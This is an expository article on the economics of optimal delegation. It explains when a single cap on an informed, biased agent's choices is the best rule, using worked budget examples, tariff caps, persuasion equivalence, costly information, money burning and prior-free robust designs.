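# Limits on delegated agents with private information: when one observed cap is enough

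## The basic model: a principal, an informed agent and a permitted set of actions

In economics, the delegation problem is how much freedom to give someone who knows more about a decision than the person in charge and would make it somewhat differently. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it when the people subject to those rules hold the relevant facts. The theory's most familiar results are ceilings. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists have used the theory to account for limits on what managers may spend, ceilings on regulated prices and the maximum tariffs found in trade agreements.

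Suppose a firm's headquarters must set the budget for a project that needs between nothing and $1 million. The manager running the project knows how much it needs, but headquarters does not. She would always choose $100,000 more than headquarters would if it had her information. If headquarters dictates a figure, the figure will often be badly wrong. If it lets her choose freely, it will overspend by $100,000 every time. It can also let her choose any budget up to a limit, such as $900,000.

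Headquarters is the *principal*, the party who delegates the decision and sets the limits, and the manager is the *agent*, the party who acts. The project's true need is the *state*, which determines the best action and which only the agent sees. The extra $100,000 is the agent's *bias*. Headquarters neither rewards nor fines the manager according to what she spends. Economists call such payments *transfers*, and most work on delegation excludes them. Headquarters also has *commitment*, meaning that it fixes the limits in advance and keeps to them afterwards. Keeping to them can be hard, because the manager's choice can reveal the state. If she is free to choose any amount and picks $500,000, headquarters can infer that the project needs $400,000 and would then like to grant her only that.

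### The model in symbols

The state θ and the action a are both measured in millions of dollars, and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)², with b above 0, so the principal's ideal action is θ and the agent's is θ + b. In the example, b is 0.1. Both parties know b and the distribution of θ, but only the agent sees θ. Ball and Gao (2023) call this the uniform–quadratic–constant setting in *Benefiting from Bias*, and much of the delegation literature uses it.

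Because the principal's loss is the square of the miss, doubling the miss quadruples the loss. A miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a miss of 0.2 gives 0.04. Squaring also means that a principal who must take one action for a group of equally likely states does best with their average. With no information, that is a budget of 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. An agent who is free to choose overspends by b in every state, which gives the principal a loss of b², here 0.01. Full freedom is therefore better for the principal than a fixed budget in this example, and would remain better until b reached about 0.29. Freedom lets the agent use her knowledge but also lets her act on her bias, so the principal looks for a limit that keeps most of the benefit of her knowledge while reducing the effect of her bias.

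The principal first announces a set D of permitted actions, called the *delegation set*. The agent learns θ and picks her preferred action in D, which is the one closest to θ + b. Both then bear their losses. The principal observes the chosen action a but not θ, and the agent cannot refuse to participate.

(Some authors measure the state from the agent's side. In Kováč and Krähmer (2013), *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, and in Jia (2026), *Random Cap*, the agent's ideal is θ and the principal's is θ − b. The economics is identical, but the formulas shift: a cap of 1 − 2b in that notation is a cap of 1 − b in the one above.)

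The problem is hard because there are no transfers. Suppose headquarters could charge the manager 2b for every unit she spent, and she weighed that charge one for one against her other losses. She would then minimise (a − θ − b)² + 2ba, which is smallest at a = θ. The flat charge would cancel her bias in every state, so headquarters would not need a limit.

The model assumes no transfers, meaning that the principal and agent cannot make payments to each other. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, note that the law may bar payments between a regulator and the firm it regulates, and that payments elsewhere may face social or ethical objections. Inside firms the objection is more practical. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, recalls his first job as a corporate planner at the Finnish conglomerate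 Ahlstrom, where factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give headquarters to get their own plans funded. He proposed that factories pay roughly a market price for the funds they borrowed. He calls that proposal a failure, and now thinks that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided. This is one economist's judgement, but it suggests that the assumption of no transfers is more than a mathematical convenience.

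### Why choosing a rule means choosing a set

If headquarters asks the manager what her project needs and sets the budget by a fixed rule based on her answer, it is still giving her a list of permitted sums to choose from. Suppose headquarters expects padded requests, so it lets her ask for up to $1 million and grants 80 per cent of what she asks. A manager whose project needs $0.4 million wants $0.5 million, so she asks for $0.625 million and gets exactly what she wants. If the project needs $0.9 million, she wants $1 million, asks for the maximum and gets $0.8 million. She can get any budget from zero to $0.8 million but nothing higher, so the 80 per cent rule is equivalent to a cap of $0.8 million.

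The same thing happens with any rule g that assigns an action g(r) to each report r, where r can be a number, a category or a long document.

1. The agent knows g before she reports. Her loss depends on the action and the state alone, so a false report costs her nothing in itself, and two reports that lead to the same action are worth the same to her.
2. She therefore looks past the reports to the actions they lead to. Call the set of those actions D. She finds the member of D closest to θ + b and sends a report that produces it.
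3. If the principal drops the report and offers her D directly, she takes the same action in every state, and both parties end up with the same losses as before.

The argument also runs backwards. Given any set D, the principal can ask for the state and promise to take whichever member of D the agent would have picked in the state she names. For the cap of 0.8, headquarters asks for the need and grants the need plus 0.1, or 0.8 if that is less. The manager has no reason to lie, because headquarters has already added the padding for her. Such a rule is *incentive compatible*: if a(r) is the action that follows report r, then

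(a(θ) − θ − b)² ≤ (a(r) − θ − b)² for every state θ and every report r,

so that the truth serves the agent at least as well as any other answer. Economists call the step from arbitrary rules to truthful ones the revelation principle. (Two details: D has to be closed, so that a closest member exists, and where two members tie, authors usually let the agent choose the one the principal prefers.)

Alonso and Matouschek (2008) state in *Optimal Delegation* that when a principal cannot commit to transfers, the contracting problem reduces to picking a set of decisions and letting the agent choose among them. Questionnaires, request forms and approval tiers matter only through the actions they make available to the agent. The principal can only remove options, so, as Kleiner observes, no rule can leave the agent better off than complete freedom would.

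The equivalence covers deterministic rules, which attach one action to each report. A principal may also be willing to use lotteries, which let the same report lead to different actions by chance. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes a principal who guards against the worst case. The best rule there requires random variation in the action, and no fixed delegation set can produce it. In the standard model, the principal loses nothing by using only deterministic rules. Ball and Gao cite a 2009 result by Kováč and Mylovanov, which assumes quadratic losses and a condition on the distribution of the state that the uniform distribution meets. Under these assumptions, the best interval of actions remains the best rule even when the principal may randomise.

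Payments would break the equivalence at step 1, because two reports could then lead to the same action with different payments. Money burning, a milder device that Amador and Bagwell study, would also break it. The principal allows an exceptional action only together with some wasteful procedure, and so chooses pairs of an action and an amount of waste. A list of actions would no longer describe the rule.

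### Where the problem comes from

Holmström posed the problem in his 1977 Stanford dissertation and returned to it in a 1984 book chapter. Amador and Bagwell report that he gave conditions under which a best delegation set exists and worked out the best single interval in a series of examples. For one quadratic example, he also proved that this interval beats every other closed and bounded set. Kováč and Krähmer call the reduction from rules to sets Holmström's "delegation principle".

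Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, kept the uniform state and the quadratic losses but let the bias change with the state, and they described every incentive-compatible rule in that setting. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, restate these rules as escalators and stairs. Over some ranges of states the agent gets her favourite action, which rises with the state (an escalator), and over others she gets one fixed action (a stair), which economists call pooling. The action can jump only at a state where she is indifferent between the lower and the higher action.

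The shape of the permitted set produces all of this. Suppose headquarters permits any budget except those strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. A manager whose project needs 0.35 would like 0.45 and chooses 0.4, while one whose project needs 0.45 would like 0.55 and chooses 0.6. The jump comes at a need of 0.4, where the manager wants 0.5 and the two edges of the gap are equally far away. Under a plain cap, the budget rises smoothly with the project's need until it reaches the cap, then stays there.

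Delegation is easily confused with two other problems. In the hidden-effort problem, which takes up the first part of Holmström's lecture, the principal cannot see what the agent does and ties her pay to a noisy result. In delegation, the principal sees the action but does not know the state, and pays nothing for performance. In advice without commitment, which Melumad and Shibano trace to a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel, the informed party only talks, and the principal then does whatever looks best given what it has heard.

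### Two meanings of "the optimum"

A rule can be optimal by either of two standards. The *full-information optimum* is what the principal would achieve if it knew everything the agent knows. In the standard model, this means a = θ in every state and a loss of zero. The *constrained optimum* is the best the principal can achieve with any rule, given that the agent's information stays private. Economists often call these "first-best" and "second-best."

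In the standard model, no rule achieves the full-information optimum, however small the bias. A rule that did would have to produce the action θ in every state θ between 0 and 1, so the agent could get any action in that range by sending the right report. In state 0.4, an agent with a bias of 0.1 would then report as though the state were 0.5 and get 0.5 instead of 0.4. Lotteries don't help, because the principal's loss is zero only if the action equals the state with certainty.

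The principal still loses little by not knowing the state if the agent's preferences are close to the principal's. The principal can always leave the agent free, which gives a loss of b², so the loss under the best permitted set is at most 0.01 when b is 0.1 and at most 0.0001 when b is 0.01.

Whether one cap is enough depends on the benchmark. In the standard model, neither a cap nor any other rule can achieve the full-information optimum. But for any bias b below one half, a cap is the best deterministic rule, set at 1 − b according to Ball and Gao's formula. Economists who call a cap optimal almost always mean this constrained optimum, under which the manager still overspends in most states.

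Both answers depend on the states lying close together. Jia gives an example, restated here with the state measured from the principal's side, in which the project needs either 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability and the bias is still 0.1. Suppose headquarters permits only two budgets, 0.4 and 0.9. In the low state the manager wants 0.5 and takes 0.4, which is much closer than 0.9. In the high state she wants 1.0 and takes 0.9. Headquarters gets its ideal action both times, as it would with any two states more than 2b apart, because the agent then prefers a small underspend to a larger overspend. The two optima coincide, and a single cap reaches neither. The best cap, 0.9, gives the ideal budget in the high state but lets the manager spend 0.5 in the low state, for an expected loss of 0.005.

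## How a single cap works, and when it is the best rule

To calculate where headquarters should set its ceiling, let the bias b be 0.25, a larger value than before that makes the numbers easier to see. The manager now wants $250,000 more than headquarters would choose if it knew what she knows.

### Finding the best cap

If the cap is ā, the manager takes min(θ + b, ā), the smaller of what she wants and the cap. The cap *binds* (changes what she does) in every state above ā − b.

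In the states where the cap does not bind, she overspends by b and the principal loses b². Those states have total probability ā − b, so they contribute b²(ā − b) to the expected loss. In the other states the miss is ā − θ, and integrating its square from ā − b to 1 gives [(1 − ā)³ + b³]/3. The sum is

L(ā) = āb² + (1 − ā)³/3 − 2b³/3, for ā between b and 1.

The slope of L is b² − (1 − ā)², which is negative when the cap is below 1 − b and positive when it is above. The best cap is therefore ā = 1 − b, and the loss there is b² − 4b³/3. This holds for b up to one half. With a larger bias, the manager would want more than the best cap in every state, so headquarters does best to fix the budget at 0.5.

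For b = 0.25, the best cap is $750,000. A manager who needs less than $500,000 takes $250,000 too much, and any other manager takes $750,000. The expected loss is 0.0417, compared with 0.0625 if headquarters sets no limit and 0.0833 if it dictates one budget. About three quarters of the loss under the cap comes from cases where the manager needs less than $500,000, so the cap does not bind.

The cap achieves the constrained optimum, but its loss is still far above the full-information loss of zero. Headquarters gets the budget it wants only when the project needs exactly $750,000.

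| Bias b | Best cap | States in which it binds | Loss with no limit | Loss with best cap | Loss with one fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The best cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss under full freedom, which is a third when b is 0.25 and 13 per cent when b is 0.1. When the agent is nearly aligned, almost all of the benefit therefore comes from letting her choose rather than from the cap.

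Small mistakes in setting the cap add little to the loss. A cap that is too high by e adds be² − e³/3, where e is negative if the cap is too low. With b at 0.25, a cap $100,000 too high raises the loss from 0.0417 to 0.0438, and one $100,000 too low raises it to 0.0445.

The calculation assumes that headquarters knows b. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same two loss functions to model a human designer who chooses which actions an AI system may take, but that designer may not know the size or even the direction of the bias.

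### Why the best cap is an average

The $750,000 cap binds when the project needs between $500,000 and $1 million, and $750,000 is the average of those needs. A binding cap sets the same spending for every need in that range, so with squared losses it should equal their average. If headquarters lowered the cap slightly, spending would move closer to headquarters' ideal for needs between $500,000 and $750,000 and further from it for needs above $750,000. At the best cap, the gain and the loss from such a change cancel.

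(Moving the cap also changes which states belong to the group. That has no effect to a first approximation, because in the state at the edge the manager wants exactly ā anyway.)

In symbols, the condition is

ā = E[θ | θ ≥ ā − b],

where the right-hand side is the average state among those in which the cap binds. With a uniform state it is (ā − b + 1)/2, which gives ā = 1 − b again, but the condition also works for other distributions. If large projects are more common, with density 2θ, the best cap for b = 0.25 rises to about $795,000. Amador and Bagwell prove a version for general payoffs: at the best cap, the average bias among the pooled types is zero.

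This gives the best cap, but headquarters might still do better with a permitted set of some other shape.

### When a gap would help

The obvious alternative to a cap is a permitted set with a gap in it. Under the earlier ban on budgets strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the manager moves down to 0.4 in some states, closer to what headquarters wants, and up to 0.6 in others, further away. If the state is uniformly distributed, these shifts average out to zero, so her average overspending stays the same but varies more. This raises headquarters' expected loss in the affected states from b² to b² + 0.0033.

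It could make things better if many more managers moved down than up, or if those who moved down had the larger bias. Alonso and Matouschek combine both possibilities in one function, which they call the backward bias:

T(θ) = F(θ) × (the agent's preferred action in state θ − the average of the principal's ideal actions over all states up to θ).

Here F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. Under the resulting test, as restated in *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (Hitzig and Niswonger, 2022), the best permitted set has no gaps if T is strictly convex, meaning its graph bends upwards throughout.

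Why should convexity matter? Suppose the bias is constant and the principal bans the actions that the agent would choose between states θ₁ and θ₂. Working through the integrals, the principal's loss changes by

2(θ₂ − θ₁) × (the average of T between θ₁ and θ₂ − the value of T halfway between them).

If a curve bends upwards, its average over any interval is higher than its value at the midpoint, so every such ban does harm. In the standard model, T(θ) = θ²/2 + bθ, which bends upwards for any bias b.

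For a constant bias b and a density f, the second derivative of T is f(θ) + b f′(θ), which must be positive to pass the test. A flat or rising density always passes, and a falling one passes if it does not fall too steeply. With b = 0.25, the density may drop by up to about 4 per cent for each $10,000 increase in need, and with b = 0.1 by up to about 10 per cent. A smaller bias therefore makes the test easier to pass, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

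The test also restricts how the bias may change with the state. If the state θ is uniform and the bias is b₀ + b₁θ, then T(θ) = b₀θ + (½ + b₁)θ², which bends upwards only if b₁ is above −½. The bias may grow with the state at any rate, but if it shrinks by more than half a dollar for every extra dollar of need, T bends downwards and the principal gains by leaving a gap.

### Amador and Bagwell's theorem

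Squared losses simplify the algebra but are not essential, since Amador and Bagwell's theorem covers a much wider class of payoffs. Jia, whose model assumes both squared losses and a constant bias, regards the squared losses as mainly a convenience and the constant bias as the more serious economic restriction.

Their conditions depend on how sharply each party's payoff falls as the action moves away from that party's best value. They define κ (kappa) as the smallest ratio, across all states and actions, of the curvature of the principal's payoff to the curvature of the agent's. In the standard model κ is 1. When κ is low, the principal minds extra variation in the action much less than the agent does for some state and action, and the conditions are harder to meet.

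Over the states in which the agent chooses freely, the principal must not gain from removing a range of the permitted actions. The theorem therefore requires that κF(θ) plus f(θ) times the principal's marginal gain from a slightly lower action never falls as θ rises. With squared losses and a constant bias b, this sum is F(θ) + b f(θ), so the condition becomes f(θ) + b f′(θ) ≥ 0, as in the backward-bias test.

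A single cap is the best rule only if the principal cannot gain by also permitting some higher action in the states where the cap binds. With squared losses and a constant bias b, the average of the states from θ upwards must exceed θ by no more than b for every such state θ. At the state where the cap starts to bind, the excess must equal b, which is the averaging condition again. In the example with b = 0.25, the excess is 0.25 at θ = 0.5 and shrinks steadily to zero at the top. A long tail of rare but very large projects could violate the condition, because the average excess would grow further up the tail.

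The principal must not want a floor at the bottom of the range. This holds when the agent always wants to spend too much, because a floor would only push her spending up, and the best interval is then a cap.

Amador and Bagwell prove that the interval is the best rule when these conditions hold. For a family of payoffs that includes squared losses, they also prove that some other rule does better if any condition fails. They then ask whether a principal should permit exceptions to the cap that require some wasteful procedure. If the principal's payoff is no more curved than the agent's, the same conditions ensure that such exceptions don't help. If it is more curved, the conditions become stricter.

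The theorem assumes that the state varies continuously. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that the best sets look different when the number of states is finite, as in the earlier example of a project that needs either 0.4 or 0.9. But as the number of states grows, every best set converges to Holmström's. A cap is therefore a reasonable approximation when there are many possible states and they are close together.

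### The link with persuasion

A principal can also steer an agent by controlling what the agent learns. In economists' *persuasion* problems, the agent may take any action but knows only what the principal has arranged to disclose. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, show that choosing a permitted set and choosing a disclosure rule are mathematically the same problem, with the roles of actions and states swapped. Their disclosure rules either reveal the state exactly or group it with neighbouring states, as letter grades group nearby marks.

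The proof uses a problem that can be read as either delegation or disclosure. A buyer must decide whether to buy a machine of unknown quality, and only she knows how good it has to be to suit her. The seller offers a menu of tests, each with its own pass mark. She picks one test and learns only whether the machine passes. Choosing a pass mark from the menu is just like choosing an action from a permitted set, as in delegation. The pass marks also divide the quality scale into segments, and the buyer makes the same decision as if someone had told her which segment the machine was in, so the menu also works as a disclosure rule.

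In persuasion terms, a cap corresponds to reporting every quality up to some level exactly and putting all higher qualities into one top category. Persuasion theorists call this upper censorship. A gap in the permitted set corresponds to giving all qualities in a middle range the same grade.

The backward bias, T, is the payoff function that Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk derive when they translate a delegation problem into a persuasion problem. In a persuasion problem with squared losses, the principal's payoff depends on the agent's average estimate of the state. The principal gains by revealing more where that payoff is convex in the estimate, because more information spreads the estimates out, and by grouping states together where it is concave.

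For b = 0.25, the curve is θ²/2 + θ/4 up to θ = 1, then continues as a straight line with slope 1. Its slope just before θ = 1 is 1.25, so it kinks downward there, which makes it worthwhile to group the highest states. Extended backwards, the straight line meets the curve again at θ = 0.5, where the cap starts to bind.

For intervals, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk get the same conditions as Amador and Bagwell, under weaker technical assumptions. Amador and colleagues also recover these conditions as a special case of a theorem that covers permitted sets with gaps. The version published in 2025 extends the equivalence to rules that use chance.

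The persuasion approach also handles an agent who can walk away. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's example is a regulator who limits the prices of a monopolist. Only the firm knows its cost per unit, c, and demand is 1 minus the price. The regulator's ideal price is c and the firm's is (1 + c)/2, so the bias is (1 − c)/2. The bias shrinks by half a unit for each unit increase in cost, which is the borderline value b₁ = −½. If all costs between 0 and 1 were equally likely, banning a stretch of middle prices would make no difference, so whether such a ban helps depends on the shape of the cost distribution. When that distribution has a single peak, a price cap is best.

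The best price cap is higher if the firm can shut down than if the regulator can make it sell at a loss. A lower cap brings prices closer to cost at the firms that keep operating, but firms whose costs are just above the cap shut down, and consumers lose the product.

### Tariff caps

Amador and Bagwell apply their theorem to trade agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization mostly promise to keep tariffs at or below a "bound" rate, which is a cap, rather than to charge particular tariffs.

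The principal here is the two governments together when they negotiate, seeking to maximise their combined welfare. The agent is the government of the importing country, which later sets the tariff. The state is the political pressure that government faces from domestic producers, measured as the weight γ it gives to a dollar of their profits relative to a dollar of consumer benefit or tariff revenue. Only that government observes γ. Its bias arises because it ignores the loss to foreign exporters, who receive a lower price when it imposes a tariff.

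In the version with linear supply and demand, a tariff of 1/6, or about 0.167, stops all trade. A government with γ = 1 would choose a tariff of 0.05 on its own, although the jointly best tariff for the two countries is zero. At γ = 1.6, it would choose 0.141, and the jointly best tariff is 0.129. If γ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1.6, Amador and Bagwell's formula gives a cap of about 0.094, which binds when γ is above 1.3. That cap is the jointly best tariff for γ = 1.45, the average pressure among the governments it constrains. The averaging condition holds here as it did for the project budget.

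The result rests on the assumption that the harm to foreigners depends only on the tariff, not on domestic politics. Provided the best cap binds at some levels of political pressure but not all, a cap is the best agreement if high pressure is at least as likely as low pressure (a nondecreasing density) and κ is at least ½. The condition on κ means that the importing government's payoff is never more than twice as curved as the joint payoff. In the linear version, κ is 2/3, and a cap is still best if the density falls slightly.

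Amador and Bagwell also study trade in differentiated products, where a tariff shifts profits from foreign to domestic firms. In that setting, a cap is best if the density is nondecreasing, political pressure is within certain bounds, and the elasticity of substitution between varieties is at least 3. They cite estimates of that elasticity of 4.6 and 9.28.

The model predicts that governments under little pressure will set tariffs below their bound rates, and many governments do. Amador and Bagwell cite a simulation by Bouët and Laborde in which world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the bound rates. This gap between actual and bound tariffs is only weak evidence that the caps are optimal, because almost any cap that is not too tight would leave some governments below it. Other economists have explained the same gap by the cost of writing detailed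 contracts.

The case for a cap also depends on the ban on payments. If the importing government could compensate the exporter without waste, the two could reach the jointly best tariff in every state, and a cap would be inferior. Amador and Bagwell therefore consider payments that are partly lost. In the linear version of their model, their conditions for a cap to be optimal stay the same as long as no more than a third of the money arrives. Above a third, the conditions become stricter, and if enough of the money arrives, the governments can do better than a cap.

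## When a single cap is not the best rule

The argument for a single cap depends on the assumptions that needs are spread smoothly, that the manager already knows what her project needs, that headquarters knows how likely each need is, and that there is only one number to choose. Most of the argument also requires that headquarters can forbid a budget but cannot make one burdensome to obtain. When one of these assumptions fails, another rule can do better, removing anywhere from almost none to most of the loss.

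### Needs that come in clusters

In the earlier example from Jia, with a bias of $100,000 and a need of either $400,000 or $900,000, permitting only those two budgets beat every cap. Jia shows that this result does not require exactly two possible needs, by replacing the two points with a smooth density that is positive everywhere but concentrated around them. As the density becomes more concentrated, the loss from the two-budget set goes to zero, while the loss from the best cap stays near 0.005.

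The clusters can also be quite wide. Suppose the need is equally likely to lie between $300,000 and $500,000 or between $800,000 and $1 million, and is uniform within each range. If headquarters permits only $400,000 and $900,000, every manager in the lower range takes the first and every manager in the upper range takes the second. The expected loss is 0.0033. The best single cap is still $900,000, but its expected loss is 0.0067 because everyone in the lower range overspends by the full $100,000. A gap in the permitted amounts is harmful mainly when projects need an amount near the middle of the gap, and here none do. This distribution fails the convexity test because its density drops too steeply at the edge of the lower cluster.

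Holes also help when the needs are evenly spaced but few, as in Anesi and Seidmann's model, which has a finite number of equally likely states from 0 to 1. As with two states, headquarters can list its own ideal budgets if the bias is at most half the distance between neighbouring budgets. With a larger bias, it has to space the listed budgets more carefully.

Let b be 0.25 and let the project need nothing, $333,000, $667,000 or $1 million. The formula gives four permitted budgets, at about $83,000, $417,000, $750,000 and $1,083,000. A manager whose project needs nothing would like $250,000, which is halfway between the two lowest budgets, and she takes the lower one. Managers whose projects need $333,000 or $667,000 also want an amount halfway between two permitted budgets and take the lower one. All four managers end up about $83,000 over what their projects need, instead of $250,000 over,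 for an expected loss of 0.0069. The best single cap, at $833,000, has an expected loss of 0.0451.

The highest budget on this list is more than headquarters would ever want to spend. It has to be that high because the manager who needs $667,000 would choose it if it were slightly lower. Anesi and Seidmann also find that, outside knife-edge cases, the agent does not get her preferred action in any state, whereas under the usual cap she gets it whenever the cap does not bind.

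Such a list depends heavily on knowing the manager's bias accurately. If she wants $260,000 too much rather than $250,000, she is no longer indifferent and moves up to the next budget in each of the three lower states. The expected loss rises to 0.132, almost as bad as under a fixed budget of $500,000. The same mistake raises the loss under the $833,000 cap only from 0.045 to 0.048. Headquarters could space the budgets more cautiously, but that would give up some of the gain over the cap.

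Anesi and Seidmann also report that with at least four states and an intermediate bias, headquarters can do better with an agent who cannot tell some of the states apart (an "amateur") than with a full expert. An agent's ignorance is normally a disadvantage, though, and the agent can often reduce it.

### When the agent has to find out first

Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the agent starts out informed. She chooses how much effort to put into an investigation, and her effort is the probability that it succeeds. She learns the state exactly if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The principal sees neither the effort nor the result. Since she works harder when she has more to gain from knowing the state, the permitted set affects what she knows as well as what she does.

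In the earlier example, with a uniform need, a bias of $100,000 and a cap of $900,000, a manager who has learned nothing expects a need of $500,000 and takes $600,000. If headquarters also bans budgets strictly between $500,000 and $700,000, she is indifferent between those two amounts and, by the usual assumption about ties, takes $500,000, which is headquarters' own best guess. Headquarters' expected loss falls from 0.0933 to 0.0833 when she is uninformed, and rises only from 0.0087 to 0.0093 when she is informed.

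The gap also makes being uninformed worse for her. Her expected loss rises by 0.01 if she is uninformed but by only 0.0007 if she is informed, so her gain from learning the need rises from 0.0807 to 0.09. Ball and Gao illustrate their results with a case in which she succeeds in learning it with probability 1 − e^(−x/κ), where x is her gain from learning and κ measures how hard information is to get. With κ at 0.05, the gap raises her chance of success from 80 to 83 per cent. Headquarters' overall expected loss falls from 0.0255 to 0.0216, and more than half of that improvement comes from her extra effort.

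In this setting, headquarters always benefits from a small gap around the uninformed manager's favourite budget. If the gap extends g on either side, headquarters gains 0.2g − g² when the manager is uninformed and loses 2g³/3 when she is informed. For small g, the loss is negligible beside the gain. This is why every optimal set that Ball and Gao find excludes the action the agent would choose before learning anything.

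Headquarters still sets a cap, but sets it higher than it would for a manager who is already informed, because a manager with more room at the top has more to gain from discovering that her project is large. In the uniform model, Ball and Gao prove that this combination of a cap and a gap is best for any bias up to 0.25, whatever the cost of information. With a larger bias, it can be better to lower the cap below the uninformed manager's favourite budget, in which case a gap serves no purpose.

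When information is very costly, the best rule can be to let the agent choose either a budget within an interval or one isolated budget so large that both parties think it too high for any project. The agent chooses the large budget only if she learns that the need is very great, because any budget in the interval would then be even worse. The prospect of using it gives her a reason to investigate.

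Headquarters may even prefer a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one, because it can remove her favourite uninformed guess and keep its own. An unbiased manager shares headquarters' best uninformed guess, so removing it hurts both of them whenever the investigation fails. The effect is modest, and the bias headquarters likes best never exceeds about 0.045 across the costs that Ball and Gao plot.

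### Exceptions that cost effort

A manager who applies for a larger budget often has to fill in more forms or collect more signatures. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, treat such chores as an incentive device. The principal requires wasted effort w(a) for each action a, so the agent's loss becomes (a − θ − b)² + w(a).

This lets a principal implement more rules. With a permitted set alone, the action can follow the agent's own preference, stay constant or jump. It cannot rise smoothly with the state while staying below what she wants, because she would choose a slightly higher action. She may not do so if a higher action also means more trouble for her.

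The waste also costs the principal money. Ambrus and Egorov assume that the agent will take the job only if a fixed wage, paid in advance, compensates her for everything she expects to put up with. Headquarters therefore pays her for the burden of the forms and for her disappointment at getting less than she wanted.

Whether it is worthwhile to require wasted effort for larger budgets depends on how much each side cares about the action. Suppose headquarters weighs a miss α times as heavily as the manager does. In the uniform case with α above 1 and αb below 1, the best rule lets her choose freely when the need θ is below 1 − αb. Above that, the budget is θ + (1 − θ)/α. With b = 0.25 and α = 2, she can have any budget up to $750,000 without wasted effort, and a larger budget of a million dollars requires (a − 0.75)² of it. She then chooses (1 + θ)/2 whenever the need exceeds $500,000. A project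 that needs the full $1 million gets exactly that, but she has to do a good deal of paperwork.

Counting the wage, headquarters loses 0.1042 under this rule, compared with 0.1065 under the best plain cap, now about $917,000, and 0.125 under full freedom. The paperwork is therefore only slightly better than the best cap. At α = 4, headquarters loses 0.167 with waste and 0.197 with the best cap, and every budget above the smallest one she would ever want now involves some waste.

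Ambrus and Egorov find that if α is 1 or less, the best rule is an ordinary cap with no waste. In that case, the agent minds the restriction at least as much as the principal benefits from it, and the principal has to compensate her. Amador and Bagwell's condition for exceptions to be useless, that the principal's payoff be no more curved than the agent's, gives the same threshold.

Waste need not rise steadily with the budget either. Ambrus and Egorov show that when low and high needs are common and middling ones are rare, the best rule can give the manager a larger budget in the middling states than even she wants. Waste that holds down low budgets has to continue at all higher ones, or she would ask for more. Giving her too much in a few unlikely states brings the waste back to zero, so headquarters can set higher budgets without carrying over the earlier waste.

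The chores may be of some use to the principal, as when extra paperwork gives headquarters better records. The qualitative conclusions still hold as long as the chores burden the agent more than they benefit the principal.

### No reliable prior

All the optimal rules so far depend on how likely each need is. A firm entering a new market may have no good estimate of that. Three papers from 2026 cover what the principal should do in that case, under different assumptions about what it still knows.

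In Jia's model, headquarters knows only the average need and that needs lie between 0 and 1, measured here in millions of dollars. It judges each rule by the expected loss under the worst distribution with that average. If the average is $500,000 and b is 0.25, no fixed cap guarantees a smaller loss than full freedom, whose worst-case loss is 0.0625. With a cap of $750,000 or more, every project might need exactly $500,000, and every manager would then overspend by $250,000, for a loss of 0.0625. With a cap of $600,000, half the projects might need nothing and half might need $1 million, for an expected loss of 0.111.

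Drawing the cap at random does better. Translated into this notation, the best lottery picks $1 million half the time, $500,000 about 7 per cent of the time, and otherwise something in between, with higher values more likely. The manager sees the cap before she chooses. The guaranteed loss falls to b²(1 − e^(−(1−μ)/b)), where μ is the average need, or 0.054 in the example. The loss falls because different distributions do the most damage under low and high caps, so no single distribution is the worst case for every cap in the lottery. This advantage disappears when headquarters knows the distribution, because the expected loss from a random cap is then an average of the losses from fixed caps, which can't be lower than the loss from the best fixed cap.

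Jia proves that if the average need exceeds the bias, no other incentive-compatible rule gives a better guarantee, however it randomizes. Otherwise, the principal has to add a second lottery over the action itself.

Headquarters may also not know the average, only the range. *Delegation without Priors* uses minimax regret, where regret is the loss compared with the full-information optimum. That optimum has no loss here, so minimising the largest regret is the same as minimising the largest loss.

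Suppose a fixed set lets the budget respond to the need and contains a budget x between b and 1 + b. A manager whose project needs x − b wants exactly x and takes it, which causes a loss of b². A set that responds to the need but contains no such budget does worse. The best fixed rule is therefore full freedom if b is at most one half, and a single budget of $500,000 otherwise.

Randomizing can again reduce the worst-case loss. With a bias of 0.5, both of these fixed rules have a worst-case loss of 0.25. If headquarters instead imposes a budget of $250,000 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the manager choose any budget between $500,000 and $1 million, the worst expected loss over all needs is 0.1875. The loss is lower because the $250,000 budget does badly for large projects, while the manager's choice does badly for small ones.

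The best rule brings it down to about 0.166. It always offers a default budget, here $408,000, and never offers anything between that and $592,000. Sometimes it also lets the manager choose freely from an interval above that gap, with a random floor and ceiling. *Delegation without Priors* also describes a version closer to an approval process. Headquarters announces the floor, the manager decides whether to keep the default or apply for more, and an application succeeds with a fixed probability.

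The randomness plays the part that paperwork played before. With squared losses, both parties care only about the average action and its variance, and both dislike variance. If μ(θ) is now the average action in state θ and τ(θ) its variance, incentive compatibility requires

τ′(θ) = 2(θ + b − μ(θ)) μ′(θ).

As long as the average budget rises with the need and stays below what the manager wants, the variance must rise too, because the added risk deters her from exaggerating her need. At the lowest need, there is no manager with a lower need to deter, so the best rule involves no risk and gives the manager the default for certain. She would prefer a slightly larger budget, so every version of the permitted set must leave out the budgets just above the default.

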